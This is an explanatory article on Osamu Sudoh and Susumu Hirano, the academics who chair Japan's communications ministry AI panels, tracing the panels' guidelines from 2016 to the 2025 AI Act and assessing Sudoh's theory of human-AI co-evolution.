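# Osamu Sudoh and Susumu Hirano: the academics who chair Japan's AI policy panels

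## Who are Osamu Sudoh and Susumu Hirano, and which panels have they led?

Osamu Sudoh and Susumu Hirano are Japanese academics who lead the expert panels on artificial intelligence at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which is responsible for telecommunications and information policy. Sudoh is an economist who moved into information studies. Hirano is a lawyer who worked in industry before he became a professor. He specialises in product liability, the law that makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective products. Sudoh has chaired MIC's main AI panel since 2016. Hirano has led the smaller groups under it that work on guidelines, and is now also vice-chair of the main panel. MIC sometimes spells Sudoh's surname without the final "h", as in its English press release *The Conference toward AI Network Society* (2022), where he appears as "SUDO Osamu".

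### Why a telecommunications ministry took up AI

MIC came to AI through networks, since it already dealt with those connecting machines to one another and to people. In 2015 its research arm, the Institute for Information and Communications Policy, ran a study group on the future of information technology. Jun Murai of Keio University chaired it, according to MIC's minutes of June 2015. In the ministry's *Report 2015* (2015), the group said it expected machines to assist or replace human brainwork, to grow more capable as networks developed between them, and to connect directly with people.

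The study group recommended an assessment of the effects and risks, and MIC convened a new panel in February 2016 to carry it out. According to MIC's draft *Rules for the ICT Intelligentization Impact Assessment Conference* (2016), the ministry did so because the spread of internet-connected devices was already increasing the amount and variety of data on networks, and MIC expected AI to speed this up. The panel was to describe the kind of society Japan should aim for, then study the effects on the economy and on people. It was also to examine the risks that systems would malfunction and that they would damage legal institutions or people's rights.

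At the end of the first meeting, Sudoh proposed replacing "ICT intelligentization" with "AI networking" in the panel's everyday title, and the members agreed. AI networking is MIC's term for AI systems connecting to the internet or other networks and working with other systems, whether AI or not. At the earliest stage, a program helps one user and has no contact with other AI. At later stages, service robots act on data from sensors around them, and transport and logistics systems coordinate without a person arranging each step. The panel also imagined people using such networks to extend their senses and abilities.

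MIC also argued that governments needed to discuss the issues together because companies would offer AI services across borders through networks, according to Tsuchiya (2018) in *Towards AI Network Society*. Keiichi Koshimizu, a parliamentary vice-minister, told the panel's first meeting that data was a source of economic growth. Koshimizu hoped to use the panel's conclusions in the government's growth strategy and at a meeting of G7 ministers in Takamatsu that April. Fumio Shimpo, a law scholar at Keio and a member of the panel, argued that Japan would struggle to take the lead by following debates under way elsewhere and should work on questions that other countries had not yet discussed.

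Any principles that came out of this could become hard law, which is legislation with sanctions, or soft law, which is guidelines and recommendations with no legal penalty. In an interview with Science Portal, *The AI Act, Part 1* (2026), Hirano explained that Japan relied on soft law for many years to avoid discouraging research and use. He calls Japan's AI Act of 2025 "semi-hard law" because it is a statute without penalties.

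Sudoh made a different argument for soft law in April 2016. According to MIC's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2016), he told the panel that standards agreed in forums and groups influence the world more than hard law does, now that so much can cross borders. He said Japan therefore had to discuss how to shape opinion in such forums and how to apply the results at home. Shimpo raised a complication at the same meeting, saying that Japanese organisations often hold back from doing something even when no law forbids it. If that is right, a guideline may reassure cautious companies that a particular use of AI is acceptable, as well as restrain bolder ones.

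### From economics and company law to AI policy

When the 2016 panel began, Sudoh was a professor at the University of Tokyo's Interfaculty Initiative in Information Studies. He drew on his background in economics as chair. At the first meeting, a member asked whether machines could make value judgements, which depend heavily on ambiguity and on shared understanding between people. Sudoh connected the problem to the "nudge" of behavioural economics, the use of psychology to steer people's decisions. He said engineers think in terms of ends and means, while economists, lawyers and social scientists consider society more broadly. He thought the gap was large, and asked the engineers to consider how society should respond to AI as well as to predict what it would do.

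Sudoh joined the Faculty of Global Informatics at Chuo University, a private university in Tokyo, on 1 April 2020. He also remained a project professor at the University of Tokyo's information school, according to his paper *The Development of CPS/DX and the Role of ELSI*. The University of Tokyo made him an emeritus professor that June. From April 2021 he directed Chuo's ELSI Center, which works on the ethical, legal and social issues that new technology raises. In his message as director, he wrote that many problems arising from digital technology still lacked suitable rules. He promised to propose new norms in partnership with everyone involved in developing that technology, an approach close to that of the MIC panels.

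Hirano worked in companies before becoming an academic. He graduated in law from Chuo in 1984 and joined Fuji Heavy Industries, the carmaker now called Subaru. In 1990 he took a master's degree in law at Cornell University and passed the New York bar examination, and he is licensed to practise there. He moved to the telecommunications group NTT in 1995, and from 2000 was general counsel at its mobile phone company, NTT Docomo. Chuo appointed him professor of policy studies in 2004. He later led the creation of its Faculty of Global Informatics and became the faculty's first dean in 2019. Sudoh joined the faculty a year later, and from then on the heads of MIC's two AI panels were colleagues.

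His years in industry shape how he approaches AI. MIC's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2016) records that at the first meeting, in February 2016, Hirano raised "category liability", the question in product liability law of whether a whole class of products is defective. Cars kill people every day, yet the law does not treat them as defective. Hirano explained that society has decided, without quite noticing, that their usefulness outweighs the danger. He doubted that people would be as tolerant of a new kind of household robot, because they are biased against what is unfamiliar and one accident might turn them against all such robots. On this view, companies cannot in practice sell the technology without public acceptance, even if engineers can show that it is safe on average.

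He had already chaired another MIC panel in 2015, on drones, wearable devices, robots and other upcoming services. *The Impact of IoT and MIC's Initiatives* (Yoshida, 2016) reported that the panel met nine times and published its conclusions that October.

### The offices since 2016

The panel that met on 2 February 2016 is called the Conference on Networking among AIs in English. Sudoh had agreed beforehand to chair it, and at the meeting he named Hirano acting chair, a deputy who presides when the chair is away. The members were academics, apart from a few practising lawyers and researchers at public institutes. In April one member, Masayuki Hayashi, pointed this out and asked for ways to bring industry into the discussion.

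MIC reorganised the panel in October 2016 as the Conference toward AI Network Society. The new members included the presidents or chairmen of NTT Data, NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu, Microsoft Japan and IBM Japan. The Conference kept its predecessor's vision of a "Wisdom Network Society", in which people live and work alongside networked AI.

Sudoh remained chair in the new body. The vice-chair was Hitoshi Mitomo, a professor at Waseda University, according to the member list that came with MIC's draft *Rules for the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2016). Hirano was one of several steering members, who assist the chair and vice-chair, and he headed the subcommittee on principles for AI research and development. A year later he headed its successor, according to MIC's revised rules of October 2017.

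| Date of list | Chair of main panel | Deputy | Hirano's other offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Sudoh | Hirano (acting chair) | |
| October 2016 | Sudoh | Mitomo | Steering member; head of the research and development principles subcommittee |
| October 2017 | Sudoh | Mitomo | Steering member; head of the successor subcommittee |
| After April 2020 | Sudoh | Mitomo | Steering member; chair of the AI Governance Study Group |
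| 22 December 2021 | Sudoh | Mitomo | Steering member; chair of the AI Governance Study Group |
| 28 June 2023 | Sudoh | Hirano | Chair of the AI Governance Study Group |
| 7 August 2026 | Sudoh | Hirano | Chair of the AI Governance Study Group |

Hirano therefore became vice-chair at some point between MIC's list of 22 December 2021, when Mitomo still held the post, and its list of 28 June 2023. Descriptions of Hirano as vice-chair since 2016 are wrong, and they overlook that he did most of his early work in the smaller groups.

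The AI Governance Study Group has lasted the longest of these. MIC created it under the Conference in November 2018 to work on guidelines for using AI and to follow the international debate about guidelines for developing it. Under MIC's *Operating Policy of the AI Governance Study Group* (2024), the chair of the Conference names the Study Group's chair, so Hirano holds the post by Sudoh's appointment.

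Outside MIC, Sudoh has chaired the Cabinet Office's council on principles for a human-centred AI society since May 2018, and Hirano was a member in April 2023, according to the Cabinet Office's *Chair, Vice-Chair and Members* (2023). At the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Sudoh sat on the expert group on AI from September 2018 to March 2019 and joined the network of AI experts in February 2020. Hirano has represented Japan at OECD meetings.

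Both men still held their MIC offices on 7 August 2026. MIC's *Members of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2026) lists Sudoh as emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo and adviser to Chuo's ELSI Center. MIC's list of 1 November 2025 still had him as a professor at Chuo, so he left that post in between but stayed on as chair. Hirano remains a professor at Chuo. An earlier MIC list shows that he was still dean on 30 September 2025, but he no longer had that title a month later.

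### What a chair can do, and who else takes part

The Conference formally belongs to the director of MIC's policy institute, who appoints the chair, the vice-chair and the advisers. Under MIC's *Rules for the Conference toward AI Network Society, Revised* (2018), the chair convenes and presides over meetings, chooses the steering members, and can invite outsiders to speak. The chair can also create subcommittees and study groups, and decides their leaders, members and how they operate.

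Meetings are open to the public in principle, but the chair may close one if openness would harm the public interest or the rights and interests of the people concerned, or for any other reason the chair considers necessary. MIC then usually publishes a summary.

These powers give Sudoh strong control over who speaks and what the panel discusses, but less over what it concludes. The rules contain no voting procedure, and the institute's officials serve as the secretariat. In 2016 the secretariat's work included drafting the interim report. When a member asked that April why the report left out the government's own role, an official answered, explaining how the secretariat had written it.

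At that meeting, Shigeo Kawashima, an information scholar, wanted the report to admit that nobody can accurately predict a technology's effects on society. Sudoh suggested saying so in the introduction, along with a statement that the forecasts still mattered for research and for the use of AI. A chair can change a report a good deal through suggestions like this, but the published text rarely shows who made them, so a sentence in a panel's report is weak evidence of what either man thinks.

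The other members also have a say, and many work for the companies that the guidelines address. In August 2026, the main Conference had 25 members, including executives from Sony, Fujitsu, NTT Data and IBM Japan, a constitutional lawyer, several computer scientists, and the head of a study group on technology for older people.

The balance is clearer in Hirano's Study Group. MIC's *Members of the AI Governance Study Group* (2026) lists 32 people. Eleven work for companies, including Google, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Facebook Japan, SoftBank and Rakuten. Two are practising lawyers, and one comes from Shufuren, a federation of housewives' associations that campaigns for consumers. Most of the rest are academics in law, computer science and related fields. Officials from other parts of government, including the competition and privacy regulators and the defence ministry, attend both panels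 as observers.

Including so many companies makes sense for soft law, because guidelines without penalties work only if companies choose to follow them. But this leaves consumers with far fewer seats than the businesses whose products they use, so the chair and the academics are largely responsible for representing consumers' interests.

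## What did they contribute to Japan's AI guidelines, and why are these not binding?

The MIC panels have helped write four sets of AI principles since 2016, and Sudoh chaired the Cabinet Office council that wrote a fifth. None carries a penalty. The first set, which applied only to developers, was a proposal for governments to discuss. Later ones also cover companies that supply or use AI. Japan's AI Act of 2025 requires the government to issue guidelines, but companies still do not have to follow them.

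### Eight principles for the G7

Sanae Takaichi, then the communications minister, presented the first set to G7 ministers at Takamatsu in April 2016. It addressed people who research and develop AI for use on networks. Hirano reproduced the list in his lecture slides, *The AI Bill and the AI System Study Group* (2025):

- **Transparency:** make it possible to explain and verify how the AI network system behaves.
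- **User assistance:** help users and give them suitable opportunities to choose.
- **Controllability:** ensure that humans can control the system.
- **Security:** make the system robust and dependable.
- **Safety:** take care that the system does not endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties.
- **Privacy:** take care that the system does not infringe their privacy.
- **Ethics:** respect human dignity and individual autonomy.
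- **Accountability:** answer to users and other stakeholders.

Japan had handed out the eight principles before the meeting as a starting point, but the ministers did not adopt them. According to Tsuchiya, Takaichi proposed that the G7 lead an international discussion about guidelines, as a "non-regulatory and non-binding international framework", and the other countries agreed. Chuo University overstated this outcome in *Prof. Hirano gives speech at Carnegie Endowment in D.C.* (2017), reporting that the results of the MIC panels had "gained approval" at the meeting.

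Japan could not have imposed rules on other countries in any case. MIC's handout, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, referred to the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security, which are also recommendations that each government carries out in its own way.

### From developers to users

Hirano headed the subcommittee that worked on the next version, but ministry officials prepared much of its material. In its issues paper of December 2016, MIC proposed a broad definition of "developer" that included anyone who combines several AI systems into one and any provider that runs a network service on AI it developed itself. MIC also suggested a principle of collaboration, and asked how non-binding principles could be made effective and whether markets could help. It then collected public comments until 31 January 2017, according to its report on the consultation (2017).

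The Conference published the *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* that July. MIC's *Release of the Report 2017* (2017) announced nine principles, the original eight plus collaboration. The collaboration principle was that developers should consider whether their systems can connect and work with others. The Conference described the draft as soft law. The draft's basic philosophy was to balance benefits against risks, favour no particular technology, avoid overburdening developers, and revise the text as necessary.

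That approach also affected the wording. The 2016 paper referred to "ensuring" that humans could control a system, while under the 2017 draft developers were to "pay attention to" controllability. A developer could consider controllability, release a system that was hard to control, and still claim to have followed the 2017 draft.

The panel disagreed about whether the 2017 draft should cover general-purpose AI, meaning a system with the broad abilities of a person. Hirano recalled this in a *Memorandum* (2024) to the AI System Study Group, the Cabinet Office panel that prepared the AI Act. He wrote that the draft included such systems "after keen debate", at a time when people mocked warnings about them as science fiction. He also argued that the government should at least track AI development, and might need safeguards like those for nuclear material. He does not say which side he took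 in 2017, but by 2024 he clearly thought the decision had been right.

In July 2018 the Conference published draft principles for using AI, which became the *AI Utilization Guidelines* in August 2019, according to MIC's presentation to the JAIPA Cloud Conference. The guidelines addressed users, and the Conference counted both companies that provide AI services and businesses that use AI in their own work as users. A developer cannot foresee every use of a system, so guidelines for developers alone would not have covered many of the risks.

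Sudoh's Cabinet Office council, which included Hirano, was meanwhile working on seven *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* for society as a whole, including government. The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, a government body, issued them in March 2019, according to the AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Factsheet 2025* (2026). The human-centric principle warned against overdependence on AI and the use of AI to manipulate people's decisions, and recommended education and the promotion of proper use.

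In its *Opinion on the Council for Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* (2018), the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks criticised the council's loose use of the term "AI". The company pointed out that the term had covered different techniques in different periods, and that some people used it for intelligent information systems in general. It argued that if the council meant the general sense, each discussion had to specify which systems it concerned, because the right conclusions would differ greatly between them. The objection also applies to the MIC drafts, since "controllability" is a different problem for a program that sorts post than for the general-purpose systems that Hirano's colleagues had argued about.

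For its *Report 2021 (Overview)* (2021), the Conference heard from 23 companies, researchers and public bodies, and found that many developers and service providers had used the various government principles as a reference for their own. But it had invited organisations with "advanced or ambitious" projects, so the hearings are weak evidence about ordinary companies. The Conference also concluded that it should review both MIC guidelines, including their scope.

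### One set of guidelines for business

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 sped up that review. In June 2023 the government's AI Strategy Council instructed MIC and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) to merge their guidelines and update them for generative AI. The ministries' *AI Guidelines for Business (Version 1.0): Overview* (2024) lists three sources: MIC's texts of 2017 and 2019, and METI's 2022 guidelines on putting AI principles into practice. The ministries published a draft in December 2023, took public comments for a month, and released version 1.0 on 19 April 2024.

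The *AI Guidelines for Business* give every company ten common guidelines: human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation. They also set out separate responsibilities for developers, providers and business users. As METI's Shiho Nagano explained in *Latest Trends in AI Governance Measures*, developers should train systems on suitable data and explain how to use them safely. Providers should stay within the developer's limits, tell customers what to watch for, and deal with vulnerabilities. Business users should follow the provider's instructions and check the data and prompts they enter for bias and privacy problems. Companies should match their precautions to the size and likelihood of the risk.

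MIC's minutes list both Sudoh and Hirano as attending the joint panel meetings of 14 March 2024, five weeks before publication, and 7 March 2025. Their attendance does not show that either man wrote or changed any part of the text. According to MIC's slides of March 2026, officials from the two ministries work on the drafting with the consulting firm PwC and a government AI safety body. Hirano's Study Group does most of the reviewing on MIC's side, and Sudoh's Conference approves the result.

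The clearest record of Hirano helping to decide what the guidelines cover is in the minutes for version 1.2. At the Study Group's meeting of 16 February 2026, he said he and the secretariat had decided to include AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and physical AI, which acts through robots and other machines.

Members then questioned whether the guidelines were ready for such systems. Shuya Hayashi, a law professor, pointed out that the text relied on periodic checks and audits by people. An agent that keeps learning may start to behave in ways its designers did not expect, so Hayashi thought it needed real-time technical monitoring and a way to cut it off. An official replied that applying the three existing roles to agents might give providers too much responsibility, and that the ministries might add a fourth role of "operator".

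Hirano agreed that the boundaries between the roles were becoming unclear. But he warned that the AI Act and companies' own procedures also relied on the three roles, so abandoning them would affect the foundations of Japan's system. He called a review unavoidable but left it for later. On smaller points, he suggested adding notes that the treatment of agents was unfinished and that autonomy is a matter of degree.

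Sudoh said local governments study the guidelines closely because they have to explain their AI projects and budgets to elected assemblies. Companies complained about the length, but local government officials wanted more detail on system design and security. He proposed separating a short account from fuller reference material. The ministries published version 1.2 on 31 March 2026, according to Kitahama Partners' *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)* (2026).

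In the ministries' latest survey, conducted in the autumn of 2025, 81% of respondents said their organisation was aware of the guidelines, but only 46% had used them in their work. These figures probably overstate awareness and use, since the survey went to members of five industry associations, including one devoted to AI governance, and respondents decided for themselves what counted as use. On the other hand, Takafumi Ochiai, a lawyer on the Study Group, noted that some companies follow the guidelines without knowing it, because a safety standard for financial firms includes part of their text.

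In one comment collected by the secretariat, the writer complained that nothing compels companies to comply and proposed some benefit for those that do. The secretariat's ideas included an award for best practice. An award might encourage a company that already wants a good reputation, but it would do little to deter one that finds careless use of AI more profitable.

### What happened to transparency

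Transparency has appeared in these texts since 2016, but its meaning has shifted.

| Text | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Eight principles, April 2016 | Ensure that people can explain and verify how the AI network system behaves |
| Draft R&D Guidelines, July 2017 | Developers should pay attention to whether people can verify inputs and outputs and explain the system's judgements |
| AI Guidelines for Business, from April 2024 | Developers and providers should give stakeholders appropriate information; users should explain their use and any faults as far as possible |
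| Guideline under the AI Act, December 2025 | Research institutions and businesses should ensure transparency to build trust with stakeholders |

The early versions covered how a system works, while the later summaries cover what organisations tell one another. This suits a market where most companies buy AI from others and cannot inspect it. But a company could supply a lot of information about a product without being able to explain why it rejected a particular person. Hirano argued in his memorandum that the law should require a plain-language explanation for decisions that affect someone's life.

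Companies have found even voluntary guidelines difficult to follow. The AI Governance Association, an industry group, told the Study Group in 2026 that transparency was one of the weaker areas in its members' self-assessments. Controllability is not one of the ten common guidelines, although it was a separate principle in 2016 and 2017. In 2017 the Conference also included it among the ideals of the Wisdom Network Society, according to the *Report 2017 (Draft)* (2017).

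### Did Japan's principles shape the OECD's?

Hirano began promoting the principles abroad before the 2017 draft was finished. In January 2017 he gave a keynote at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, where he outlined the Japanese proposal and argued that it needed the approval of the United States and other countries. He had already presented it at the OECD in Paris. MIC and the OECD held a joint conference on AI in Paris that October.

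At the second meeting of the OECD's expert group on AI, in Paris in November 2018, both men presented the MIC texts on developing and using AI and urged the group to reflect them in the OECD's principles. Chuo University described the meeting in a March 2019 news item and credited the two men with helping to bring about the OECD's work on AI principles. A second item, in May, covers the group's next meeting, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January. Sudoh presented the draft *Social Principles* at a public event there the day before the meeting, and he and Hirano asked the experts to take account of the draft too. The OECD adopted its principles in May 2019.

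The university employed one of the men and was about to employ the other, and neither item identifies a sentence in the OECD's principles that came from Japan. The experts already had a draft by November 2018, so the two professors were asking for changes to an existing text. The OECD's final transparency principle, as Hirano describes it, calls for plain explanations and lets people challenge a decision, whereas MIC's summary of the 2017 counterpart mentions only verification and explanation.

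There is better evidence that Japan helped to start the discussion. In Turin in September 2017, ministers from all seven G7 governments agreed to a declaration that referred to "the debate initiated by the 2016 G7 ICT Ministerial in Takamatsu" and gave MIC's guidelines as an example of what followed. Hirano claims in his slides that Japan "led" international standards. MIC's 2026 white paper claims only "active input" into the OECD's principles, which fits the evidence better.

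### A law without penalties

By 2024 the government was considering legislation. Hirano told Science Portal that opinion polls had found many people worried about AI, and that the Cabinet Office set up the AI System Study Group that summer in response. In February, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had outlined a bill that would have made companies with advanced AI systems notify and report to the government.

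Businesses mostly opposed new rules. Preferred Networks told the Study Group in *On the Legal System for AI* (2024) that it would be hasty to legislate so soon after publishing the *AI Guidelines for Business*, and that the government should first assess what companies were doing voluntarily. The company also opposed starting with strict rules and relaxing them later, arguing that Japanese companies would have lost the international race by then. Keidanren, the main business federation, surveyed its members and reported a similar preference for existing law and guidelines, with binding rules only for risks that current law could not cover.

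Hirano also wanted to begin with existing law, but in his memorandum he was much less confident that this would be enough. He asked whether employers using AI were complying with the ban on indirect sex discrimination, and suggested that ministries enforce such laws more actively. In a section headed "The problem that ethics alone is not enough", he described a system in which regulators supervise voluntary rules and threaten legislation if companies ignore them. He added "current laws alone may not be sufficient" to five of his proposals, including compulsory explanations, independent audits and a right to opt out of AI decisions.

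He also pointed out that guidelines can have legal effects. If a person harmed by AI sues, a court may use a published guideline to decide whether a company was careless or its product defective. A company would not be fined for ignoring the guidelines, but it might find it harder to defend itself in such a lawsuit.

Japan's parliament passed the AI Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. Under Article 7, businesses that use AI must cooperate with government measures. The government must prepare guidelines in line with international norms under Article 13, and under Article 16 it must investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance or advice. One Asia Lawyers Group noted in *Japan's AI Legislation* (2026) that only Article 7 of the Act's 28 articles really addresses companies.

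Hirano defends this "semi-hard law" by arguing that a law imposing penalties needs evidence of a problem, and that many risks of AI have not yet materialised. He therefore thinks the government should enforce existing laws, find out where they fail, and then regulate those gaps, perhaps by amending the laws for particular industries. He compares the AI Act to Japan's Equal Employment Opportunity Act, which had no regulatory force until it was later amended.

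In his comparison, the European Union takes a precautionary approach, sorting AI systems by risk and imposing duties and penalties before harm occurs. The United States prefers "permissionless innovation", in which companies can try new things without prior approval. He warns against looking only at federal policy, since states such as Illinois have passed their own AI laws. Japan lies between the two, and he thinks it can learn from problems that appear in America first.

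Hirano says some members of the Diet argued that a duty to cooperate was too weak. The government had explained that Article 7 requires only best efforts and that nobody can enforce it. Hirano replied that legislators could hardly define the conditions for punishing a problem that had not yet arisen. His argument is convincing for speculative dangers, such as AI that surpasses humans, but less convincing for the problems in his own memorandum. He cited American court cases about harm that had already happened, and a Japanese scandal in which the recruitment site Rikunabi predicted which students would turn down job offers.

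His plan also depends on the government finding out where the law fails. Applicants rejected by an AI system may never learn why, and Hirano acknowledges that opacity makes it hard for victims to prove their case. Without compulsory disclosure or audits, a lack of cases could mean either that the law is working or that the harm is going unseen. This makes the investigations under Article 16 more important than their modest wording suggests.

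*Norms in New Technological Domains* (2025), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, raises doubts about whether the government can carry out the guidelines. It found that only MIC and METI had officials with AI expertise, and that even theirs was limited. It judged that soft law may work in Japan because most businesses accept government norms, but that guidelines often fail to reach small companies and that malicious actors will ignore them. It attributed Japan's preference for soft law partly to a public more relaxed about AI than people in the West, though the polls Hirano mentions make this explanation look incomplete.

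The government issued its guideline under Article 13 on 19 December 2025. The Cabinet Office's summary lists ten elements, which match the ten in the *AI Guidelines for Business* almost exactly. The new guideline covers more people. Under it, national and local government should take the lead in using AI and account for how they use it, and citizens should learn about AI and use it responsibly. Hirano told his Study Group in February 2026 that the existing guidelines remain in force under the Act, so the panel's revisions still matter. In July 2026 the cabinet approved a second national AI plan, promising constant review of the whole system, including the Act.

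## How does Sudoh think people and AI should develop together?

Sudoh expects AI to take over much of the work of reaching fixed goals efficiently. He thinks people should respond by becoming more creative, with AI as one of their tools, and he calls this process co-evolution. He set out the argument in *The Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Human Co-evolution*, an article for MIC's policy journal that cites a government draft of 27 December 2018. He presented it as his own view, not that of the panels he chaired. The core of the argument comes from his 1995 book on complex networks, so most of the theory is older than deep learning, the technique behind today's AI.

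### Technology as a disturbance

Sudoh rejects the idea that technology alone determines how society changes. He draws on the American scholars Michael Piore and Charles Sabel, who argued in 1984 that technology alternates between periods of variety and uniformity. At a branching point, several techniques compete, and local economic conditions help to decide which one wins. Sudoh adds that companies then invest heavily in the winner, and that their rivals copy it because developing an alternative is riskier. The uniformity lasts until a change in markets, politics or technology makes the alternatives affordable again. On this account, the AI boom of the 2010s depended on global networks, a flood of data, cloud computing and suitable markets, as well as on better algorithms.

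He combines this with systems theory. A social system is self-organising if it can create a new order through interactions among its parts and with its surroundings. The French economist Jacques Attali called anything that disturbs the existing order "noise", and argued that change enters a system where it is open to the outside. Sudoh thinks a new technology can set off this kind of reorganisation. This is why he expects AI to change institutions as well as individual jobs, but the theory can't be used to predict whether the new order will be better.

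### Three kinds of action

Sudoh divides what people do into purposive, conforming and creative action. A care home has examples of each.

Purposive action means using known methods efficiently to reach a given goal, such as planning the quickest round for handing out medicines. People have relied heavily on it to judge one another's ability because it is easy to measure. Deep learning is very good at optimising, so Sudoh expects AI to replace people in some of this work. His examples include chatbots that sell goods or answer enquiries, self-driving trucks, and machines that take X-rays and blood samples.

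Staff in the home also learn the unwritten rules their colleagues expect them to follow, and may lose the group's trust if they break them. Following these rules is conforming action. Sudoh counts caring work as conforming action too, following Kai-Fu Lee, an AI researcher and investor who wants people to spend more time on jobs that need compassion. Such jobs also involve some optimising, so AI could draw up the schedule while a care worker comforts a resident.

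This category combines compassion and group pressure, which can conflict. A care worker who reports a colleague for rough treatment acts out of compassion but breaks the group's norms. Separating the two would be clearer, because Sudoh thinks compassion is difficult for AI and wants creative people to question group pressure.

Creative action means connecting information from different areas of life and changing how one connects it. It includes questioning goals and norms that other people take for granted. A care-home worker who also runs a community garden might ask why residents spend the day being looked after, then reorganise the home around work they enjoy. Sudoh assigns creative action to people. He thinks only a few have been able to do much of it so far, because most people's activities and information stay within a narrow range. AI could help many more people find and combine ideas,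 and creative action might then become central to social life.

### Why people should belong to several networks

For Sudoh, a network is a form of organisation in which independent people communicate freely and benefit from their differences. But he sees a constant danger that a few members will accumulate the information and authority, turning the network into a closed hierarchy. His safeguard is for people to belong to several networks at once. In his diagram, A and B share one network but also belong to others, so each brings in information that the other lacks. Combining this information develops their individuality and creativity, and keeps the shared network from stagnating.

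Sudoh's article explains how belonging to several networks helps creativity better than it explains how this helps autonomy. Presumably, people can disagree with one network more safely if they have another source of friends, income and information. If so, the networks' independence from each other matters more than their number. An employee whose housing, union and social life all depend on one company belongs to several networks but has little autonomy.

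The same problem arises if one technology company runs many of the networks. Sudoh came close to this point in *The Human-Centred AI Society and Human Evolution*, a talk he gave on 16 December 2018. He welcomed Microsoft's policy of opening its AI tools to everyone, but said that it also let the company collect data, and that American technology giants were steadily accumulating such data. He did not develop this in the article, although it is a serious problem for his theory.

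Sudoh uses these ideas to support the Conference's vision of a Wisdom Network Society. In its *Report 2018*, which he quotes, the Conference predicted that people and AI systems would work together seamlessly to create and share knowledge. It also warned of the danger of depending too much on AI, a worry Hirano shares. The Conference's answer was "wisdom", which it defined as the human ability to imagine how people and society should be and to solve the problems involved in getting there. People would connect their wisdom through networks. Wisdom in this sense is close to Sudoh's creative action, since both involve choosing goals. The three kinds of action and the argument for overlapping networks are Sudoh's own.

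### What people would need to learn

Sudoh thinks that preserving human dignity and intelligence as AI spreads will take deliberate effort. In his 2018 talk, he said that people would be unable to cope with AI unless they evolved, by which he meant a radical reform of education. He was proposing a three-level plan to the University of Tokyo.

Students would begin with philosophy and logic. They would learn that all knowledge depends on a point of view, and that how people live affects what they notice. Sudoh's example was the sun, which people know as something that warms their bodies and helps plants grow before they know it as an object of physics. He wanted students to be able to move between disciplines and examine their own assumptions.

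At the middle level, students would learn statistics, practise turning problems into mathematical models, and study a range of AI algorithms so that they could choose and combine them. Sudoh considers this essential if people are to control AI as a tool. At the last level, students would use powerful computers on real projects and learn by trial and error.

This plan suits an elite university better than it suits the wider public whose creativity Sudoh hopes to release. It offers little to a truck driver who loses a job to AI. In the talk, Sudoh cited Lee's forecast that repetitive jobs would disappear within five years and routine work within ten. The first part was wrong, since many people still had repetitive jobs at the end of 2023.

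Sudoh told the Liberal Democratic Party that, if Japan introduced a basic income, about 40% of the value added by AI should go towards it. The economist Christopher Pissarides had argued that mass unemployment would make a basic income necessary, and suggested taxing high earners to pay for it, but Sudoh thought this would raise too little. He did not explain how to calculate the value added by AI. If a shop uses AI to order its stock, its profits also depend on its staff, location and suppliers, and a tax office would struggle to isolate AI's contribution.

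### Does the argument survive creative AI?

In the article, Sudoh wrote that deep learning is poor at creativity and strategy because these require handling relationships in many dimensions at once. AI results in mathematics have since made this claim outdated. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, 2026). By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to check but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

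Sudoh could reply that mathematicians chose both problems. The AI systems found new ways to reach a given goal, whereas creative action in his sense includes questioning the goal. But by that standard, much of what human scientists do is not creative either. That would be awkward for Sudoh, because his favourite description of creativity comes from Rita Colwell, a former head of the US National Science Foundation, who said the most exciting research uses knowledge from one field to answer questions in another. Researchers can do that without questioning why anyone wants the answer.

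His division of labour between people and AI depends on the false premise. If AI can also come up with original ideas, people cannot rely on creativity to keep their work valuable, and teaching them to be creative may not protect their jobs. This also weakens his education plan. Philosophy and statistics still help people judge an AI system's output, but studying algorithms seems less likely to give them control over a system that is better at mathematics than they are.

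The case for belonging to several networks does not depend on the premise, because people who get all their information from one source are easy to control however capable the machines are. The idea that people should decide what kind of society they want does not depend on it either, because that idea is about who has the right to choose. It would hold even if AI systems were better at planning.

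### How his talks changed

In 2018 Sudoh was fairly relaxed about using AI to watch and influence people. He described a visit to the Chicago police, who were using 30,000 cameras and data on weather, the economy and crime to predict where killings were likely. The police told him that homicides had fallen by 44% since 2016, although that comparison cannot show that the software was responsible. He acknowledged the concern, raised in a Japanese documentary, that the system might violate human rights. But after seeing the high-crime districts, he thought the police had to go that far.

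He also reported a plan in Nice to use cameras to detect irritation among tram passengers and spray a calming perfume. Sudoh's only comment was that some people in Japan would probably criticise it. Three months later, his council's *Social Principles* warned against using AI to manipulate people's decisions.

Sudoh's subjects changed with the technology. In his slides for an MIC forum in March 2022, he covered virtual worlds and blockchain as well as AI guidelines. By early 2024, his main subject was generative AI. In *Generative and Multimodal AI for Digital Transformation, and Human Social Action*, he returned to the three kinds of action, but he no longer described AI as poor at creativity, and he left compassion out of conforming action. He also added a warning that people could use generative AI to spread false information and draw large parts of society into harmful conformity.

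He had also become less focused on unemployment. The 2024 slides include a projection that by 2060 Japan will have 80 people aged 65 or over for every 100 aged 20 to 64, and he concluded that the country could not manage without AI.

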